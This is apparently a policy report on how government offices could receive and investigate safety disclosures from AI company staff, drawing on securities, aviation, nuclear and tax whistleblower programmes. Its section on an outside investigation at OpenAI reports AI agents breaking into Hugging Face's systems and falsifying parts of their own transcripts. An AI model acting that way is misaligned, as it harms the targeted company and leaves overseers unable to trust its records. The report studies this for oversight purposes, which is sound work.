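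The SEC has recently rejected a larger share of claims. In 2025 it made awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, it denied all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal year 2026. But by the end of that year it had made 65 awards, the most since 2023. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency less generous than it used to be.

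A more informative measure is how often whistleblowers contribute to the agency's important cases. From 2021 to 2023, the SEC posted between 148 and 201 notices a year of actions worth over $1 million, and in 2024 it granted awards in 28 such actions. Whistleblowers therefore seem to have helped with between one in seven and one in five of these cases. This estimate is rough because the SEC makes many awards long after it posts the notice. Of the 47 people who received awards in 2024, 27 had prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and 20 had significantly helped one already under way.

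That is a good record for a disclosure programme. Without these 27 people, the agency would have missed their information or found it much later, and even more routine inspections would not have guaranteed finding it. OSHA has no equivalent figure for its retaliation complaints because it does not judge whether the worker's original report was useful.

Outsiders sometimes received awards for their information. Ten of the 47 awards in 2024 were based at least partly on "independent analysis", meaning the person had examined material that may have been public and found something others had missed. An academic who noticed that a company's published test scores could not be right would be doing the same kind of analysis.

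Even a good tip leads to a case only if the agency chooses to bring one. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2023 and 348 in 2026, according to the National Law Review, while the number of tips rose. The SEC described the drop as a deliberate choice to concentrate on serious violations, and because some people send many tips, it is hard to say how much the number of useful ones has grown. Still, the SEC is probably less likely now than in 2023 to act on a sound report of a moderate violation.

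### The SEC and retaliation

The SEC is one of the few specialist regulators that both receive whistleblowers' reports and can sue employers for retaliating against them. It brought only five enforcement actions for retaliation between the start of its whistleblower programme in 2011 and September 2024.

In the same period the SEC brought 32 actions against people and companies that had obstructed whistleblowers, including 11 in fiscal year 2024. One was against J.P. Morgan Securities, which paid $18 million over settlements that stopped clients from voluntarily contacting the SEC. Seven other companies together paid more than $3 million over employment, separation and other agreements that required employees to give up their right to whistleblower awards. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that their company's agreements did the same.

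The difference between 32 and 5 is probably due largely to evidence. An SEC lawyer can read a contract and see that it forbids contact with the government, and the same contract may bind hundreds of people. A retaliation case needs witnesses, personnel files and a judgement about the employer's reasons, and it normally concerns one worker. SEC staff may also think that workers can bring retaliation claims themselves. The SEC's expertise in finance has not made it a substitute for OSHA or a court in retaliation cases.

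An award can partly compensate a whistleblower for a lost career. In 2025 a group of whistleblowers, some of whom had suffered hardships because of their reports, shared about $12 million. The average award that year was about $1.3 million, roughly ten times the average Sarbanes-Oxley settlement that GAO found for 2007. But average awards are misleading because a few people receive most of the money. In 2024 one whistleblower received about $82 million of the $255 million awarded. A worker whose employer dismisses her for an accurate report receives no award if the case ends in a small penalty.

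### Aviation: John Barnett's two cases

Two federal agencies handle whistleblower complaints in aviation. When an airline mechanic or an aircraft factory worker reports a violation, FAA inspectors investigate the safety problem. They can visit the factory, examine parts and records, and require repairs. If the employer punishes the worker, OSHA investigates the retaliation.

John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's factory in North Charleston, South Carolina, which builds the 787 airliner. He reported that sharp metal shavings had been left near flight-control wiring and that the factory had lost track of defective parts, and he feared that workers had fitted some of them to aircraft. Boeing disputed his account, but in 2017 the FAA confirmed part of it. The agency found that the factory could not locate at least 53 parts that failed to meet requirements, and ordered Boeing to correct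 the problem.

Barnett filed his retaliation complaint with OSHA in January 2017, alleging Boeing had marked him down and obstructed his career because of his reports. The law gives OSHA 60 days to decide such a complaint, but OSHA took nearly four years. It dismissed Barnett's complaint, finding no reasonable cause to believe Boeing had broken the whistleblower law. Barnett asked an administrative law judge to hear the case, which was still pending when he died in March 2024.

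The FAA's finding could help Barnett show that he had reasonably believed something was wrong, but it could not show why his managers had treated him as they did. That was a question for an employment investigator, and expertise in aircraft gives no particular advantage in answering it. OSHA may have been right to dismiss the complaint, but even if it was, the decision came far too late to be much use to either side.

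The aviation law also gave Barnett no right to take his complaint to federal court if OSHA was slow to decide it (a "kick-out" right), so he had to wait for OSHA. The Senate's AI bill would give AI staff that right.

Expertise does not guarantee good results at safety regulators either. In 2007 an FAA supervisor allowed Southwest Airlines to keep flying 46 aircraft that were overdue for crack inspections, although inspectors in his office had raised concerns about the airline. The Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded in 2008 that the office had become too close to Southwest. In October 2024 the Inspector General reported that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective.

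Both findings matter for AI. The supervisor at Southwest's FAA office had enough technical expertise, but someone outside the office needed to check his decisions. An expert AI office could quickly develop the same problem, because many of the people qualified to judge a frontier model have worked for one of a few companies or hope to.

### Nuclear power: a regulator that treats retaliation as a safety problem

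The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States and stations inspectors at operating plants. Workers can report a concern, which the agency calls an "allegation", to one of these inspectors in person or to the agency by telephone or in writing. A board of NRC staff then decides how to handle each allegation. It can send inspectors, ask the plant's owner to investigate and reply, or pass suspected deliberate wrongdoing to the agency's criminal and civil investigators. The NRC then writes to the person who raised the concern to explain what it found.

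This procedure brings in technical judgement at the start. If a worker reports that a backup pump has failed several tests, engineers who know the plant's design can say within days whether the failure is urgent, and they can also check the pump. Asking the owner to investigate saves the agency work but might reveal who complained, so the board has to weigh that risk first. An AI receiving body would face the same choice whenever only a handful of people had seen an evaluation.

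A natural measure of such a programme is its substantiation rate, the share of allegations that reviewers confirm at least in part. It is a much better measure of disclosures than the SEC's awards, because a confirmed allegation counts even if nobody pays a fine. But it counts a minor paperwork error and a serious defect equally, and an agency can raise its rate by discouraging vague reports, some of which might have been true. A rate of 30% could be excellent if the other 70% of allegations came from workers who had good reason to raise a concern but were mistaken.

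The NRC's treatment of retaliation is the most useful part of its model. Its rules forbid plant owners to punish workers for raising safety concerns, and its staff can investigate violations and fine the company. The NRC reasons that dismissing one engineer may frighten her colleagues out of reporting defects. If staff at a plant seem afraid to speak up, the agency can also ask the owner in writing what it will do about it.

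The NRC cannot order reinstatement or back pay, so the engineer also has to file with the Department of Labor to get her job back. She may do badly there, since nuclear workers had a 3% success rate in Moberly's figures. Having an expert regulator with inspectors on site evidently did not make retaliation claims easy to win at OSHA.

### Tax and money laundering: specialists without speed

Congress created the IRS Whistleblower Office in 2006. Tax officials are qualified to judge a report that a company has hidden income, and in large cases the law entitles the whistleblower to 15% to 30% of what the IRS collects. Yet whistleblowers in such cases have recently waited an average of more than ten years for their awards.

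The law causes much of the delay. Before it pays a whistleblower, the IRS has to audit the taxpayer, wait for any appeals, collect the money and wait until the taxpayer can no longer claim a refund. More staff could shorten the audit and the review of the whistleblower's claim, but not the time the taxpayer has to appeal. The ten years are also the wait for payment, and the IRS may have begun using the information much sooner.

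Until a 2019 law relaxed taxpayer confidentiality rules, the IRS could tell waiting whistleblowers little about what had happened to their reports. The same law gave tax whistleblowers their first federal protection against retaliation and assigned retaliation complaints to OSHA. For about thirteen years before that, Congress had invited employees to report their employers to a specialist office without protecting their jobs.

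The Treasury's programme on money laundering began with a different weakness. Congress established it in January 2021 without a guaranteed minimum award or a dedicated fund to pay awards, and added both in December 2022. Until then, a bank employee with evidence of money laundering had to risk her career for a reward that might be nothing, even though her report would go to the agency that knew the most about the subject.

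### What could carry over to AI

The table compares these programmes with California's arrangements for AI.

| Field | Who examines the disclosure | What the regulator can do | Who can order a remedy for a dismissed worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | SEC lawyers, accountants and market specialists | Examine regulated firms, demand documents, seek penalties | OSHA or a court |
| Aviation | FAA inspectors | Inspect factories and airlines, impose fines, ground aircraft | OSHA, then a judge |
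| Nuclear power | NRC engineers and investigators | Inspect plants, impose fines, shut down reactors | OSHA, then a judge or court |
| Tax | IRS examiners | Audit taxpayers, collect tax and penalties | OSHA or a court |
| AI in California | Attorney General's staff | Demand documents, sue over violations | A court |

Several features of the specialist programmes need no licensing power. California's Attorney General could, as the SEC does, put technical specialists on the team that sorts reports and have separate staff answer callers' questions. Investigators could stay in contact with the person who made the report, who may be their cheapest source of expertise. The office could explain the result to that person, as the NRC does, and publish how many reports it confirmed and how many people sent them.

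Where state law forbids silencing agreements, action against them would also work well in an AI programme, because it needs lawyers rather than people who understand model evaluations.

The NRC's practice of investigating retaliation as a safety problem in its own right would be harder to copy. It works because the same agency receives reports of both safety defects and the dismissal of workers who raise them, and because a plant's owner needs the agency's approval to keep operating. AI companies need no comparable licence in California or New York. If a company's staff seemed afraid to raise concerns, an attorney general could ask what it planned to do about this, but the company would have less reason to answer seriously.

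The power to inspect makes the largest difference. When Barnett said that parts were missing, the FAA could send inspectors to check. If a tester tells California's Attorney General that a model can plan a cyberattack, the office can demand the company's test results, at least if it suspects a violation, but SB 53 gives it no right to rerun the test. Even if an expert on its staff read the results and thought the tester was probably right, the office could not confirm it. Among the bodies that now accept reports from AI staff, only the EU's AI Office has clear authority to access and evaluate the model.

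## Surveys and case histories: what insiders expect from a receiving body

An AI company employee who is thinking of reporting a danger has usually never dealt with the office that would receive her report. The new AI channels have no published record, so she has to guess whether the staff there would understand her report and act on it. A survey of AI company staff and a study of 30 older whistleblowing cases provide some evidence about what insiders expect, though both have serious weaknesses.

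### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a Berlin nonprofit that advises AI company staff and campaigns for stronger whistleblower protections. It asked staff at frontier AI companies how confident they were that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Every respondent answered "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All", according to *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and AIWI's founder, Koch.

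Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents. In June 2025 Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, quoted several of them and promised a full analysis in the coming months, but AIWI does not appear to have published one. Koch described the method in a podcast interview around August 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, while the survey was still open. AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own contacts and also put out a public call for responses. It collected no names. Koch gave several other results:

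- about half of respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks;
- 55% did not know that their company had a whistleblowing policy, although the company claimed to have one;
- over 90% did not know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers.

These percentages could come from a sample of as few as 11 people, since 6 out of 11 is 55% and 10 out of 11 is 91%, though the real sample may be much larger. If 11 employees chosen at random all lacked confidence in the government, as many as 24% of their colleagues could still have some confidence, at the usual 95% level of certainty. With 100 employees, that figure would fall to 3%.

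AIWI did not choose its respondents at random. People in its network probably worry more about AI risks and whistleblowing than their colleagues do. All the respondents wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which AIWI was campaigning for at the time, so the sample may have been mostly sympathisers. But the most frightened employees may not have dared to answer. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had attended training on internal whistleblowing.

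The wording also combines understanding with action, so an employee who thinks officials would understand her report but do nothing would give the same answer as one who thinks they could not follow it. Ganz and Koch treat the result as evidence that a lack of expertise in government prevents insiders from raising concerns. That may be true, but some respondents gave other reasons. One would not contact the government without knowing the right person or agency, and another believed that using a government channel would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Publicity and legal advice would help these two more than hiring engineers would.

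The answers Koch described also predate SB 53, the EU's reporting tool and New York's portal. Ganz and Koch later reported that the California Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. Staff may have become more confident since then, or they may not have noticed these changes.

The survey is therefore good evidence that some staff at frontier companies expect little from government, and of their stated reasons. It cannot show what share of staff feel this way or whether distrust is greater at one company than another.

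AIWI has since prepared what appears to be a new survey, developed with Coventry University and open to staff of six companies. It plans to check that respondents are genuine by asking about details only insiders would know and looking for contradictory answers. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Like AIWI, a government office that accepts anonymous reports has difficulty verifying people without learning something about them.

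### Thirty whistleblowers, 1978 to 2020

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers, mostly from outside the technology industry, to learn how a dedicated AI whistleblower office might attract reports. They randomly sampled 30 cases from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one compiled by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases, which include that of John Barnett of Boeing, come from 15 industries, and 73% are American.

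For each case, Beri and Baker spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the employer and what happened. They left a field blank rather than guess, so many of their results are ranges. They found that 12 of the 30 whistleblowers had doubted that a report would lead to action and 5 had not, but they could not tell for the other 13. The share who had doubts is therefore between 40% and 83%, depending on how many of those 13 did.

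| What discouraged the whistleblower | Yes | No | Unclear | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 17–60% |

In the table, fear of retaliation and loss of social standing were about as common as the belief that nobody will act. The table therefore does not support the claim in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) that this belief is "the primary deterrent to whistleblowing". It does suggest that protection from retaliation would remove only some of the reasons for staying silent. A tester who was certain of keeping her job might still see no point in writing to an office that would not read her report.

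Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases, most often through harassment or unjust dismissal. The range accounts only for missing information. A random sample of 30 also has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83% did so in their last report. "Outside" includes newspapers and WikiLeaks, so the share who went to a regulator may be lower. Beri and Baker point out that an earlier British study, which did not select famous cases, also found that whistleblowers turned to more independent recipients over time.

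Many of the people who contact a receiving body will already have told a manager and been ignored, so the employer may guess who they are even if the report is anonymous. Staff at the receiving body should ask early whom the person has told and what the company said. The company's reply could also matter legally, because a manager's dismissal of the concern may count as the failure to respond that the Senate's AI bill requires.

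### Famous and successful cases

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful whistleblowers, and mostly famous ones. This affects their findings in different ways.

The sample includes only people who spoke up. An engineer who noticed falsified safety tests but said nothing, thinking nobody would care, could not appear on either list. Doubt about action is therefore probably more common among all witnesses to wrongdoing than among these 30 people, though the difference cannot be estimated from this study. The 83% figure for outside reports is probably too high, because whistleblowers rarely become well known when a company quietly fixes the problem after an internal complaint.

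The retaliation figure could also be too high, because cases that end in a dramatic dismissal are more likely to make the news. An AI tester's risk of being punished for contacting California's Attorney General depends on who else knew about the danger and whether the office protects her name, among other things, so it would be a mistake to tell her that the risk is 60%.

The low rate of anonymity is the least reliable finding. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers, or 13%, are known to have sought anonymity. Journalists prefer to write about people they can name, and those are the people who reach lists of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker also think stress may have stopped some people from considering anonymity, and they warn that 13% is unlikely to hold for whistleblowers in general. Anonymity was more common among AI industry insiders. Six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024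 open letter did so anonymously, as did the insiders in 16 of the 22 cases AIWI has compiled from AI and large technology companies. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, but it would be a serious mistake for a receiving body to take the 13% as a sign of low demand and not offer an anonymous channel.

### AI staff who tried official channels

Few AI company staff have publicly described taking a safety concern to an official body. None appears to have described using the channels in California, New York or Brussels, which is unsurprising because those channels are new and mostly confidential.

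In one earlier public case, Microsoft employee Shane Jones found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. According to AIWI, after trying internal channels he went to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, and to the Senate. Microsoft updated some of the product's safety features but kept it on the market. AIWI attributes the changes to his public escalation, so publicity may have mattered more than the officials' response.

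Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla, which then put him under surveillance and imposed sanctions on him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but was still unemployed when AIWI published its account. The OpenAI staff who complained to the SEC in July 2024 about their employer's agreements had seen no resolution by June 2025, according to Wilson and colleagues. Eleven months is not unusual for a securities investigation, and the SEC may have been working on the complaint in private, but coworkers deciding whether to go to the SEC could see no result.

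Internal channels have also disappointed people. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast that interviewed Koch, was an outside tester of GPT-4 before its release. He thought the testing project was too small and the early safety measures ineffective. By his own account, he asked friends in AI safety for advice and then went to OpenAI's board, and the company dismissed him from the project. Koch also described a Google employee who lost their job after alleging research misconduct. The employee had happened to use the word "fraud" in emails to the company, which helped bring the complaint under whistleblower law. With different wording, the same evidence might not have supported a claim. The employee found a suitable lawyer only through a friend, and Google later settled.

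Some staff took their concerns to knowledgeable people with no official power. TIME reported in March 2024 that employees of AI companies had shared their worries privately with Jeremie Harris and his colleagues, who wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department. Harris said the group had become a "de-facto clearing house" for concerned researchers. They could understand the concerns and pass them on without names, but they could not investigate a company or protect anyone's job.

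All 16 anonymous cases in AIWI's collection, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, reached the public through journalists. A confidential report to a regulator would not normally become public, so AIWI could not have counted it, and the cases therefore do not show that insiders prefer journalists to regulators. One survey respondent said the press might be the most effective recipient for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel if one had existed.

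Staff may also want advice before they report anything. Insiders repeatedly asked AIWI how to get an expert's opinion on a worry without revealing confidential information, so it set up *Third Opinion*, a service that finds independent experts and passes questions to them anonymously. The SEC's hotline answers questions about eligibility and confidentiality, but an AI tester would also want to ask whether an evaluation result is unusual. Only someone who understands evaluations could answer that, so if an office had no technical staff, the tester might give up before making a report.

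### Why few reports may not mean few problems

If people report only when they expect a useful response, the number of reports depends on the receiving body's reputation as well as on how much is going wrong. Suppose 40 AI company employees discover a serious danger in one year, and only those who expect the Attorney General's office to understand and respond write to it. If half of them expect this, the office receives 20 reports. If only a tenth do, it receives 4. It would also receive 4 if just 8 employees had discovered a danger and half of them had trusted the office, so a legislator who saw only the number of reports could not tell which had happened.

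In a related argument about rewards, Beri and Baker say that whistleblowers have less to gain by reporting if an office fails to penalise companies after true reports. Handling reports well therefore helps to attract more of them. This could matter more in AI than elsewhere because the industry is small. Koch estimates that perhaps a few thousand people worldwide are well placed to notice the most serious problems. Many of them know each other, and one ignored or misunderstood report could discourage a whole team. The office might then find it hard to justify hiring engineers to read only a few reports a year, although the lack of engineers may be one reason it receives so few.

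Neither AIWI nor Beri and Baker tested this directly, for example by counting reports before and after an office hired technical experts. The best evidence comes from inside companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. The study does not prove that reports prevent trouble, because well-run companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws. But it is a good reason not to treat a low number of reports as reassuring.

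A low number of reports can have other explanations. Beri and Baker note that the SEC's whistleblower programme started slowly, possibly because few people knew about it. Companies may also fix problems after an internal report, which is the best outcome, so the authorities never receive one. A high number doesn't prove trust either, since two people sent the SEC thousands of tips.

More information would help to separate these explanations. AIWI wants companies to publish how satisfied whistleblowers were, how many complained of retaliation, what share reported anonymously, and whether staff know about and trust the system. A public office could publish most of this too. For example, if California's first summary in 2027 lists three reports, that number would be fairly reassuring if a survey found that most covered employees knew about the Attorney General's hotline and trusted it to respond,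 but it would be almost no evidence about the companies if most had never heard of the hotline.

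## Investigation reports: the technical work a complaint requires

No receiving body appears to have published a full investigation of a safety disclosure by AI company staff, so outsiders can't tell how much work such an investigation takes. But an invented case can show which skills and legal powers an investigator would need. The closest real example is an investigation by three outside researchers at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. It concerned a security incident rather than a whistleblower's report, but the researchers described their access, records and difficulties in unusual detail.

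### An invented case: the skipped test

The company, the tester and the model in this case are fictional. A large developer in California promises in its published safety framework to test, before each release, whether the model gives expert help in making a biological weapon. In March it runs the test on an early version of a new model, which gives little useful help. It then trains the model for six more weeks, partly on biology papers, and releases it in May without repeating the test. A tester on the safety team objects. Her manager replies that the March result is good enough, and the tester reports the company to California's Attorney General.

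Her report claims that the company broke its promise and that the released model may be dangerous. The office could prove the broken promise with the framework, the test records and the release date. To assess the danger, it would need biologists and access to the model. Under SB 53 the broken promise is a violation even if the model is harmless, so an office with little scientific expertise could win a case against the company without knowing whether it was dealing with an emergency.

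The table lists what the whole investigation would require. For example, a biologist with no right to see the test results can only guess at the danger.

| Step | Skills | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Model evaluation, interviewing | Authority to receive trade secrets and protect the sender's name |
| Urgency | Biology, model evaluation | Emergency power to restrict the model |
| Jurisdiction | Regulatory law | Authority to share the report with other agencies |
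| Preserving records | Digital forensics, security | Orders against deleting records, with penalties |
| Access to the model | Model evaluation, security | Right to use the exact version, without its usual safeguards |
| Reviewing or repeating the test | Model evaluation, biology | Right to demand test records and run new tests |
| The company's reply | Regulatory law, model evaluation | Power to question staff under oath |
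| Finding | Regulatory law | Power to sue, fine or order a fix |
| Any retaliation | Employment law | Access to personnel files and witnesses |

### From intake to preserving the records

Someone who has run model evaluations should join the first interview with the tester, or at least write the questions:

- Which version did the company test, and which did it release?
- What training came in between?
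- How close did the March version come to failing?
- Where does the company keep the results, and who can see them?
- Whom has she already told?

A lawyer could read these questions from a sheet but might not see why the biology papers matter. An evaluator would know that extra training on a subject can improve a model's answers about it. Staff should also tell the tester what not to send, because the test questions and the model's answers may contain details too dangerous for an ordinary government inbox.

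The urgency of the case depends largely on the March result. If the early version could barely answer a student's questions about microbiology, six weeks of training probably did not make it dangerous. If the early version came close to failing the test, a biologist should look at the case the same day. Even then, the Attorney General could only ask the company to withdraw the model, because SB 53 gives the office no power to order a withdrawal.

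Lawyers would do most of the work on jurisdiction. They would check whether the developer is large enough to have to follow its own framework, and would read the promise closely, since testing "each release" is a wider commitment than testing "each new model". They would also look for recent changes to the framework because, according to LawAI, employees can report a large developer that makes a material change without publishing a justification. If the company deleted the promise in April without publishing one, it may have committed a different violation. Any employee can report a violation, so the lawyers would not have to decide whether the tester counts as a "covered employee".

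Next, the office has to stop the company from deleting evidence. A letter demanding "all relevant records" could miss the most important ones. A forensic specialist would ask for the saved copies of the model from March and May, the settings and full results of the March test, the log of the training in between, and the messages in which managers approved the release. The specialist would also ask how long the company keeps each type of record, in case its systems delete old files automatically.

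The letter itself could expose the tester if it asked only about the one test that she and a few colleagues knew the company had skipped. The office could reduce this risk by demanding the records of every safety test before the May release, but its staff would then have more to read.

### Finding the right model and repeating the test

By the time the office investigates, the company may have updated the model several times. The public version probably has safeguards that make it refuse questions about biological weapons, so testing it on the company's website would reveal little about what the model can do if someone bypasses them. Investigators need the May version with its safeguards off, and proof that it is the same one the company released. They also need secure computers or supervised access at the company, because a leak could be worse than the danger they are investigating.

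Investigators should review the existing test before running a new one. An evaluator would compare the version number in the March records with that of the released model. If the numbers differ and the company has no later results, the office has most of the evidence it needs on the broken promise. The evaluator could also check whether the March test was sound. It would offer little reassurance about either version if it had only twenty easy questions, or if the company scored the model's refusals to answer as a lack of knowledge.

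Repeating the test requires biologists who know which steps in making a weapon are hard, because a model that recites a textbook may not help with those steps. The biologists would ask both versions the same questions and grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the May version did much better than the March one, the office would have an urgent problem. If it did no better, the tester's fear of a dangerous release would look unfounded, but the company would still have broken its promise.

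The company might reply that the extra training was too minor to require a new test. A lawyer can say what the framework requires, but an evaluator has to judge whether the training was minor. As a quick check, the evaluator could give both versions of the model ordinary university biology questions, which pose no danger. A large improvement would undermine the company's argument, but a small one would not prove it right, because a model can gain specialised skills that such questions don't test.

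Vague promises make this dispute harder to settle. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, point out that California's Office of Emergency Services could specify the details of the assessments developers must carry out. If it required a new test after any further training on biology, investigators would hardly need to debate whether that training was minor.

The tester should have a chance to answer the company's reply, since she may know it is incomplete. In their guide to AI whistleblowing law, Ganz and Koch recommend independent fact-finders, clear deadlines and opportunities for the whistleblower to contribute. The final report should give separate conclusions on whether the company broke its promise and whether the model is dangerous. If it said only that the complaint was "substantiated", readers might think the office had found a dangerous model when it had found only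 that a test was missing.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they conducted the study. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days on its premises over three visits, and published their report on 26 August.

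OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from an online message board that the agents had used, which contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

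The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and examined selected passages themselves. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, or about $22,000 per investigator per day on site. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. A state attorney general with a similar case would have to pay for the credits or accept them as a gift from the company under investigation.

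The AI agents also made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the important findings. Wijk and colleagues think a competent human would have avoided most of these errors given enough time, which nobody had.

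The model the investigators used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two main models involved in the incident. They noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out, and they found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A government office could use another company's model instead, but it might then have to send one developer's secrets to a competitor unless the model ran on the government's own computers.

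### Checking that the records are complete

Technical skill mattered most when the investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them everything they needed. On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, they randomly sampled messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each message. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

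For the third visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI selected them with a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. The investigators sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had transcripts of nearly all the agents that mattered, although some transcripts had short gaps.

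The additional records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They estimate that this happened in at least 7% of transcripts, though every case they found was a small experiment and easy to spot. They might have missed the falsification if they had accepted the first set of records as complete.

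Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's willingness to share more data and do not accuse it of hiding anything. A company can leave out important evidence because its staff searched for the wrong words. In the skipped-test case, the developer might hand over the records of six safety tests and forget a seventh that an outside contractor had run. An investigator who knew how such tests work would look for gaps in the test run numbers or compare the records with the computing time the company had used.

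### What a voluntary investigation could not cover

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were sound. A whistleblower might well want to report these matters. An attorney general with the power to demand records could choose the questions, at least where the office suspected a violation.

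The investigators also could not use the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that outsiders could not test how the model would behave in other situations. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data from its staff, though they spoke to nine of the company's researchers in some depth.

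The agreement allowed OpenAI to remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas the private version contained more than a hundred. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators might have to require this after serious incidents.

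The skipped-test case would be much smaller than METR's. Its records might fit in a few folders, and an evaluator could probably compare the version numbers in an afternoon. But OpenAI cooperated with METR and invited the investigators back twice. A company that expected a lawsuit would probably have its lawyers dispute each request, so even a simple case could easily take longer than the four weeks METR and Redwood spent on a very complicated one.

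### Technical questions in a retaliation complaint

Suppose the developer dismisses the tester three weeks after she contacts the Attorney General, and says her work was full of errors. The person deciding her retaliation complaint needs technical knowledge mainly to judge whether her work was really poor and whether it was reasonable for her to believe that the model could help make a biological weapon. That person does not have to find out whether the model can actually do so.

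Ganz and Koch describe a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. The tester's expertise could therefore count against her. If she heard that the company had skipped a test and could easily have looked up the results, she might have to explain why she did not, even though a receptionist who heard the same thing might reasonably believe it.

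An investigator could ask an outside evaluator, in a page or two, whether a competent tester could have thought, given the framework, the March results and the manager's reply, that the company had broken its promise. The evaluator should see only what the tester had seen at the time, because someone who knew that the May version had passed a later test might find the tester's fears less reasonable than they were.

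The company's complaint about her work is harder to check. An expert could review ten samples of her code and ten of her colleagues', without knowing who wrote which. If her code had about as many errors as theirs, the company would have to explain why it dismissed only her. If hers had far more, the company would have a better defence. The investigator would need the power to obtain the colleagues' code, and the company would probably object that the code was a trade secret.

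Employers can also argue that reporting safety problems was part of the tester's job and that the law does not protect such "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn of this defence and want legislation to rule it out. Safety researchers are especially vulnerable to it because they routinely raise concerns in their work. Engineers could contribute little to this dispute because it depends on the wording of the statute.

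An employment agency therefore needs only occasional technical help, and it should not wait for the other office to finish testing the model. Otherwise, the tester could go without a salary for months while biologists settled a question that isn't part of her complaint.

### In-house, borrowed and outside experts

An agency can hire its own experts, borrow them from a public AI institute or consult outside experts as needed. Ganz and Koch would accept either in-house staff or "ready access" to people with enough expertise to evaluate disclosures. Each arrangement has its own conflicts of interest and confidentiality problems.

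An in-house expert can join the first interview, learn from each case and work under the office's own secrecy rules. But one person is unlikely to be an expert in model evaluation, biology and cybersecurity, and skills in this field can go out of date quickly. A candidate from an AI company may also have a financial stake in it. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at the AI company Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. A former engineer who still owned shares in the company would lose money if an investigation damaged it. The office could require new staff to sell such shares where possible, or keep them off cases about a former employer.

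Staff from a public institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would already know how to test advanced models and handle dangerous results. But these institutes have usually tested models with the developers' consent, and a company might show their staff less if it knew they might later help a prosecutor. The agency and the institute would also have to agree on whether a borrowed expert could use what she had learned in confidence during an earlier visit.

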